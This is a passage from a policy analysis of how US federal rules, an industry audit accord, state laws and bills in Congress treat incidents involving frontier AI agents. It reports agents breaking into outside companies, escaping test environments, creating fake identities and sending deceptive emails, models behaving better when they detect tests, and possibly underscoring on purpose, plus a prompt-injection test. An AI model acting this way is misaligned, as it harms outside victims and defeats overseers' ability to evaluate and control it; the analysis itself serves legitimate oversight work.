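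The dates remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have its standards in place, which is slightly odd because the auditor would presumably check those standards. This may help if the auditor can point out that a proposed standard is too vague to check, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

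### What the auditor would check against

The accord has no detailed public rules for the auditor to check a company against, as there are in a financial audit. The signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but until they agree on some, the auditor will have to rely on each company's own minimum standards.

This means two companies can easily do very different things and both keep the promise. One auditor might read a policy stating that test environments have no internet access, confirm that a manager signed it, and report that the control exists. Another might spend a month trying to reach the internet from inside a test environment. Anthropic's description of its test environments would probably have satisfied the first auditor.

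Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She also warns that customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for assessors would probably bring it business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor, who would probably benefit too, asks for rules that would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to be sceptical of the remedy they propose, but comparing the accord with a financial audit shows that the gaps they describe are real.

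The profession has started to fill some of these gaps. Desai mentions a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established type of report on how a company protects its customers' data, with technical tests of AI agents that the auditors repeat every quarter. Repeating the tests makes sense because an agent's tools and models can change between annual audits. But certifying a business's customer-service agent is very different from judging whether a laboratory can contain an unreleased model that is better at hacking than most people.

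### Who is independent enough to do it

The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Financial auditing works the same way, and this need not corrupt the result, but in the United States a public oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can discipline them. No one does this for AI audits. The accord also does not require auditors to be accredited, so a company could hire a firm that has never examined a frontier model.

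The people who know most about these models tend to have worked with the companies that make them. Curi describes complaints about METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the companies.

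Large consultancies and audit firms have fewer such ties, but most have less experience of frontier models. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect other issues, such as how often a model creates weaknesses in software. Syphard also has a commercial interest, because Booz Allen sells evaluations. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. This would guarantee expertise but little else, because the reviewers would be studying a competitor's secrets.

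Each company could hire a firm of technical specialists to test the models and the containment, and an assurance firm to examine records, decisions and incentives. Desai agrees that both kinds of expertise are necessary. The specialists would still need oversight, as Irregular's mistakes showed.

### Who reads the report, and what happens next

In Mascellino's account of the accord, the external auditor reports to the committee of the company's board. Mascellino doesn't mention any reporting to the public, the government or the company's customers, so an auditor could tell the committee about a serious weakness without anyone else hearing of it. The EU's Code at least requires companies to pass outside evaluators' reports to a regulator.

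The committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord contains no penalty if the problem isn't fixed, and Duball found no announcement of an enforcement mechanism. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The accord does not require a company that fails its audit to delay a release, or an auditor who resigns in protest to tell anyone why. None of the four points gives a victim a claim for compensation.

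A bad report could still hurt the company. If directors ignored a written warning and somebody later sued, the warning would show that they had known of the danger. An insurer or a large customer might also refuse to do business without seeing the report. These pressures could be strong, but they depend on the report being thorough and on somebody outside the company being able to obtain it. They also give the company a reason to ask for a narrow audit.

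### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest and competent auditor may get misleading results, because models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs of this. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

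Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 4% of ordinary tasks, but in only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%, less than a third of the true figure. Running more tests would reduce the margin of error but not this bias. Counting only the tests that the agent did not recognise may not remove the bias either, because an agent may recognise a test without showing it.

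The same difficulty affects the NSA's benchmark in a different way, since a model might deliberately score below the threshold.

Auditors can reduce the problem by relying less on artificial tests. They could examine a sample of an agent's real work, although this raises questions about customers' privacy. They can also test the controls instead of the model, because a blocked internet connection stays blocked whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. The accord's emphasis on controls therefore seems sensible, and an auditor with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on containment, permissions and logs.

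Models also mistake real systems for tests. The Claude models that broke into real companies had explained away evidence that the systems were real. A model that has learned to suspect that any situation is a test may take risks with real systems because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

Tests of agents can cause harm even when a government runs them. Nolan reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its evaluations in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. Auditors who want realistic tests will face the same trade-off between realism and safety.

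### Whether a voluntary start is good enough

Supporters can point to the accord's speed. The companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and if they meet their deadlines, each will have an auditor by the end of the year. By contrast, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will take effect more than three years after the Act itself, and Congress has not agreed on any comparable law. A short agreement is also easier to update as the technology changes, and nobody yet knows enough about auditing frontier models to write a good detailed standard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but notes that questions remain unanswered.

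The accord leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Lawmakers could more easily require what companies already do, and they would have some experience to draw on. But a voluntary arrangement can also become a reason not to legislate. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves and argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. That argument is hard to reconcile with an agreement to hire outside auditors.

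Critics doubt that the companies' goodwill will last once safety becomes expensive. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying of the June order that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the September terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants strong legal liability and regulation because the American people, not the developers, suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions.

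The critics are right about enforcement, but some of the accord's other weaknesses would be easy to fix without a new law. The six companies could publish their minimum standards in January, name their auditors and what those auditors may examine, and release a summary of each finding and their response to it. Refusing to take even these steps would suggest that a company did not take the promise seriously. Bills in Congress would go further by making some audits compulsory.

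The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the deadline for the standards, so it will probably have to decide how the government should handle the technology before any auditor has finished an audit.

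## US federal agency rules that already bind AI developers

The September accord is voluntary, but older laws let federal agencies impose some binding duties on AI developers. As of December 2026, those duties come from consumer protection law, disclosure rules for listed companies and the terms of government contracts. None of the older laws requires a licence for a frontier model, and Congress did not write any of them with AI agents in mind.

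### The reporting rule that never took effect

The government came closest to requiring reports on frontier models in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have made the largest developers report their plans for the next six months to the government every quarter. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

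A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The threshold for models was ten times the EU's, so the earlier hypothetical model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would have fallen below it.

According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal rested mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. The reports would have concerned training, not release, so they could have covered an internal model like IM1 if it was large enough.

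### The FTC: broken promises and hidden aims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices by most companies, including AI developers. The FTC treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. A company would probably break the law if it advertised that its agent never deletes files without asking when the agent often does. A practice can also be unfair without any false claim if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

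The companies' public safety promises could therefore have some legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could sue. The FTC would find it harder to sue over a promise few customers knew about, because it would have to show that the promise mattered to them.

Section 5 does not require companies to report incidents, so it sets no reporting deadline. The FTC can demand documents and answers, but it must first learn of the incident. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company later violates that order.

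In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises the FTC's theory that AI companies have led people to expect their systems to pursue the user's objectives, so steering a system towards a different, undisclosed objective may be deceptive. Hallucinations that result from technical limits would not count as deception, but misleading customers about how often they occur might. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

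The FTC is mainly concerned with political slant, but the theory applies at least as well to AI agents. An AI travel agent that secretly favoured airlines paying its developer a commission would be pursuing an objective the customer had not chosen, and it could spend the customer's money before anyone noticed.

The theory could also apply to well-intentioned changes. Suppose the software firm from the earlier examples finds that its hiring agent marks women down, and adjusts the rankings without telling recruiters. EU law will require the firm to deal with such bias, but the undisclosed adjustment might be deceptive under the draft statement. The firm could probably satisfy both by explaining the adjustment clearly. Arnold & Porter warns that the risk extends to companies that build on a model or fine-tune it, even if they have little control over how it works.

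The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which outputs are accurate, and that it exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing when a company has made a specific false claim about its product, but weaker when the FTC infers a promise of objectivity from general marketing.

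Comments closed on 31 July, and the statement still appears to be a proposal. Even a final version would add no new duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Courts would still decide each case under Section 5, and they would also decide the draft's claim that Section 5 can override some state AI laws.

### The SEC: four business days

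Publicly traded companies have a firmer deadline. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, a public filing for investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* gives the deadline as four business days after the company determines that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that determination. The Attorney General can allow it to delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

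Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent company have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, selling a record $81.3 billion in shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private in late October, when Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to go public first.

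*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed making it harder for large companies to stay private, so that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to make these disclosures. Anthropic has since listed and now has to make them, but OpenAI still does not.

The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. According to eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, the unauthorised activity must happen "on or conducted through" the company's information systems and jeopardise those systems or the information in them. An agent that attacks another organisation from a developer's servers meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. If OpenAI had been publicly listed in July, the incident in which its agents took over one of its own research clusters would have fitted the definition more clearly than the one in which they broke into Hugging Face.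 The definition focuses on the company's own systems because the SEC's job is to protect the company's investors.

Whether an incident is material depends on more than its immediate cost. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* also lists damage to a company's reputation or its relations with customers or suppliers, and possible lawsuits or investigations, including by foreign authorities. An inquiry by the EU's AI Office could help make a technically minor break-in material. But a loss that would ruin a small supplier might matter little to investors in a company the size of Anthropic.

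A company can voluntarily disclose an immaterial incident under a different item of Form 8-K, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* reports that companies increasingly do so. Strauss and colleagues propose adding a separate item for AI incidents. If the SEC defined these incidents by what the AI did, regardless of who owned the damaged systems, a publicly traded lab would also have to tell investors about serious harm to outsiders.

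In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal or substantially narrow both the Form 8-K requirement and the annual disclosures about managing cyber risk (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The rule appears to remain in force.

### CISA's unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 required CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write a detailed reporting rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finalize it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. Until the rule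 takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

Under the new system, a covered organisation will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The proposed rule covers an organisation in any of 16 sectors if it is too large to count as a small business or meets a test specific to its sector. Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* notes that information technology is one of the 16, so a frontier laboratory would very probably be covered. If one part of a company qualifies, the whole company does, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* explains. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations.

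*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) lists four kinds of incident that would have to be reported to CISA: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; and a significant compromise through a third party. The affected computers need not be critical infrastructure themselves. At public meetings in June, companies complained that this would bring CISA too many reports of little value. CISA asked them for more precise wording but did not commit to any change.

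Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) says that a covered organisation must have "experienced" an incident to have to report it. This is the most important limit for agents, because it puts the duty to report on the victim. If a laboratory's agent breaks into another company, that company has to report it, although the laboratory may be the only one that knows what happened. The laboratory would have to report only the damage to itself.

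A listed company might also have to report the same break-in twice. CIRCIA exempts companies that send a substantially similar report to another agency, but the proposed rule did not list any existing requirement that would qualify.

### Conditions for selling to the government

The government can also impose duties as a customer. The White House budget office issues memos on how agencies should buy and use AI. These bind the agencies and affect companies only through contracts. Memo M-25-21, from April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Hiring is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. A federal agency that bought the software firm's recruitment agent would therefore need much the same information from the firm as a European customer would.

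A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing. A third memo, from December 2025, carries out the executive order that bars agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". This memo directs agencies to ask language model suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and to give users a way to report bad outputs. None of the three memos creates a general duty for developers to report when an agent misbehaves.

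Contract clauses already require defence contractors to report cyber incidents affecting certain sensitive data within 72 hours of discovery. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that a similar 72-hour rule was nearly ready for contractors across the government that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. These contractors would also have to meet security standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, proposed a clause specifically for AI suppliers that also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The clause would bind only suppliers whose contracts include it.

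These clauses are enforceable, and a company that depends on federal business has a strong reason to obey them. But they protect only the government's own data and systems, so an agent that a supplier was testing for a commercial product could break into a hospital's network without triggering any of them.

### The FCC's doubtful authority

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, to look into a broader rule, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that the FCC's chair would open proceedings. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard, so AI developers have no duties under one.

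An FCC standard would also be vulnerable in court. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, and a language model is not a telephone service merely because people reach it over a network. The FCC would therefore have to tie a standard to communications, as it did when it asked whether state AI laws effectively prevent companies from providing telecommunications services, a question quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The attorneys general replied that the FCC lacks the power to override these laws. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez called that power "dubious at best", according to Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog. The FCC could more plausibly regulate an agent that makes telephone calls, since it already has rules on automated calls.

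### Voluntary standards for agents

NIST, which includes CAISI, does most of the federal government's technical work on agents. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor tested how well an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted prompt injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new attack that the testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Both the model and its defences are now old, but the result shows why a standard should require testers to adapt their attacks to the agent, since a fixed list of known attacks could make a weak agent look safe.

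In early 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, then launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST also proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. With reliable identifiers, victims such as Hugging Face might have known at once whose agents had broken in. However, an agent that breaks in with a stolen password would appear under someone else's identity.

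None of this work binds developers, but it could become binding if a regulator or a contract required companies to follow it. For example, the coming rule for federal contractors will require them to follow NIST's security standards.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or take many steps that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The report creates no new rules, but FINRA's existing rules on supervising staff and keeping records apply whatever software a firm uses. Under federal banking rules, a bank must also notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to, whether the cause is an AI agent or a human hacker.

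### An agent breaks into a supplier's servers

Suppose a publicly traded US lab is testing an agent in December 2026. The agent escapes its test environment and uses a stolen password to enter the servers of a small private company that stores test questions for the lab. It copies the questions and the company's staff records. The lab discovers the breach on Monday 14 December and decides on Wednesday that the incident is material.

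| Federal body | Who must tell it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | The laboratory | Tuesday 22 December |
| CISA | Nobody until the new rule takes effect; then any covered company that suffered a qualifying incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it occurred |
| Agencies that buy from either company | A company whose contract has a reporting clause covering the affected data or systems | As the contract states, often 72 hours |
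| Banking regulators | A bank that uses the supplier, if the break-in seriously disrupts the bank | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| FTC, FCC and Commerce Department, including CAISI | Nobody in this case | None |

The laboratory could still dispute its duty to the SEC. The SEC's definition of information systems includes those a company uses but does not own. The laboratory keeps its test questions on the supplier's servers, so those servers probably count. If the agent had broken into a stranger's servers instead, the laboratory would have a much better argument that it had no cybersecurity incident of its own.

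CISA's rule might not help much even once it is in force. The supplier may be too small to be covered. The laboratory would be covered but could argue that losing some test questions was not a substantial loss. The more serious loss is the staff records, which belong to the supplier.

If the laboratory were private and had no relevant government contract, it would not have to tell any of these agencies. These rules also would not require it to tell the supplier, which might not know about the break-in. OpenAI was in roughly this position in July, since its shares were not listed and CISA's rule was not in force. The Super Intelligence Force has since told AI companies to report rogue behaviour. Most would probably comply, but the Force has not identified a law that requires them to.

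A simple remedy would be to require any company whose agent enters someone else's system without permission to tell the owner and CISA within 72 hours of finding out. CISA probably could not add this requirement to its rule, because CIRCIA limits the reports to incidents that an organisation has experienced, so Congress would have to change the law.

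## State laws and bills in Congress on incident reports and audits

California requires frontier developers to report some incidents, including ones that involve unreleased models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Federal law has no reporting duty specific to these companies. The main bills in Congress reuse much of California's wording, and all would override at least part of the state laws.

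### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

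A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- **Access to weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or removes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
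- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** people lose control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer:** the model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

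A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

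Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A large developer that fails to report an incident, publishes a misleading statement about its safety work or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

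SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit. An earlier version would have required one every year from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Unlike the White House accord, the final law lets the state seek a penalty if a company promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it.

### Would SB 53 have covered the break-ins?

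SB 53's reporting duty does not depend on whether a developer has released the model, so it avoids the AI Act's main difficulty with IM1, OpenAI's internal research model. An incident involving IM1 could be reportable under SB 53 if OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

The Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify, though. Nobody reported any injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the only remaining ground is deception of the developer. The exclusion for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer might not apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test. But OpenAI could argue that its agents got past its controls without deceiving anyone, and that stealing test answers does not show a greater risk of mass casualties. California could reasonably reply to the second argument that a model that breaks into dozens of servers unprompted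 might well do something worse. The first argument would be harder to answer without evidence that the agents had misled the company.

The break-ins by Claude models fit the definition even less well. Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to deceive Anthropic to reach it.

California's definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers the relevant kinds of agent behaviour, but only when the harm is on the scale of a disaster. An agent could break into ten companies in a month and copy their customers' data without its developer having to report anything. Such a pattern might appear in the summaries on internal use, if testing counts as internal use, but those summaries are confidential. Starting in 2027, the public will get only an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

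SB 53's protections for employees might have helped more. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An anonymous report from the OpenAI employees who noticed the agents' behaviour in late May could have alerted the company's leaders, but if it was held until a quarterly meeting, it might have reached them after the attack.

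### New York's law from January

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. They also changed the test for which developers count as large from computation to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

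New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Hochul announced in December 2025 that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A developer that discovered a qualifying deception on Monday 1 February 2027, and recognised it as such that day, would have to tell New York by Thursday 4 February but could wait until 16 February to tell California.

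A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the reports must state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and private individuals cannot sue under the Act. The department has broad power to write rules, so it could explain what counts as deceiving a developer.

All the break-ins happened before the RAISE Act's start date. Because the amendments closely follow California's approach, a similar break-in in 2027 would probably fall outside New York's reporting duty too.

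### Frontier models below 10^26

California's reporting duty might not cover an incident, even one that injured people, if the model was trained with too little computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. The law counts those stages too, so the figure can be compared with California's threshold.

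Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not be frontier models under SB 53. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Mythos could still have exceeded the threshold but Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. If this outsider's guess is right, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the break-ins by Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to California, even if the break-ins had injured somebody. SB 53 encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them.

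Anthropic would be a frontier developer even if it had trained only one model above the threshold. Its framework would have to cover that model but not its models below the threshold, even if one of them was better at hacking.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers many more models. Under the formula given earlier, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach California's threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters and the EU's at about 110 billion.

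Kaplan was mainly discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits. But pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so on its own it would be a poor guide to agents.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and review them every year after that. The state could keep a computation threshold for small companies and cover every general-purpose model made by a company that spends more than a set amount on AI. A regulator could check spending fairly easily, and a more efficient algorithm would not exempt such a company's best model.

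### Four proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits twice a year. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's section on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

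Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays its terms from Reuters. Anthropic circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October. All four are proposals, so none of the terms below is binding.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Audits | Incident reports | Power to block a model | Liability | Effect on state law |
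|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Twice a year | Developers must publish how they respond to critical safety incidents | None reported | Up to $1 million a day for violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Yearly for large developers; the largest also need a licensed verifier | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order; no new claim for victims against developers | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |
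| Senate draft (under negotiation) | Developers of the most advanced models | Klobuchar wants testing with government experts; who runs the tests is disputed | None reported | Yes, and the company could go to court | A duty of care to design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's bill (circulated draft) | Frontier developers | Periodic, by registered evaluators who need no licence | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Only by court order | No details reported | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, and also stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

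None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the last action on H.R. 9925 as its referral to two committees on 23 July. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when the new one takes office on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

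### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would change California's list of incidents so that loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its models on 20 July, so under this bill it would probably have had to report by 23 July, if IM1 or Sol exceeded the computation threshold. The Claude cases are less clear, because the bill does not define loss of control and Anthropic's test environments had given the models internet access.

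The report would go to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department and any state attorneys general who asked for such reports. The bill would not require OpenAI to tell Hugging Face.

Its audit rules would fill several gaps in the September accord. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

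Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including for internal use. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hide a bad report from the regulator.

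The verifier's standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is a weak point. Read literally, it would allow a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths (100 expected deaths) if the model would also speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 people. A verifier would also struggle to estimate either the risk or the benefit. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits if a catastrophe followed, which might attract more firms to the work but would give them less reason to be careful. The main check on them would be the threat of losing their licence.

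Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. These orders could stop development and internal use as well as sales. The government could have halted work on IM1 if the model met this high standard, which an EU recall could not have done. But the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

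Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. If Kaplan's figures are typical of the industry, the bill could miss many of the models it is meant to cover unless it also let officials lower the threshold.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds for casualties and damage, so the two proposals differ mainly in who decides.

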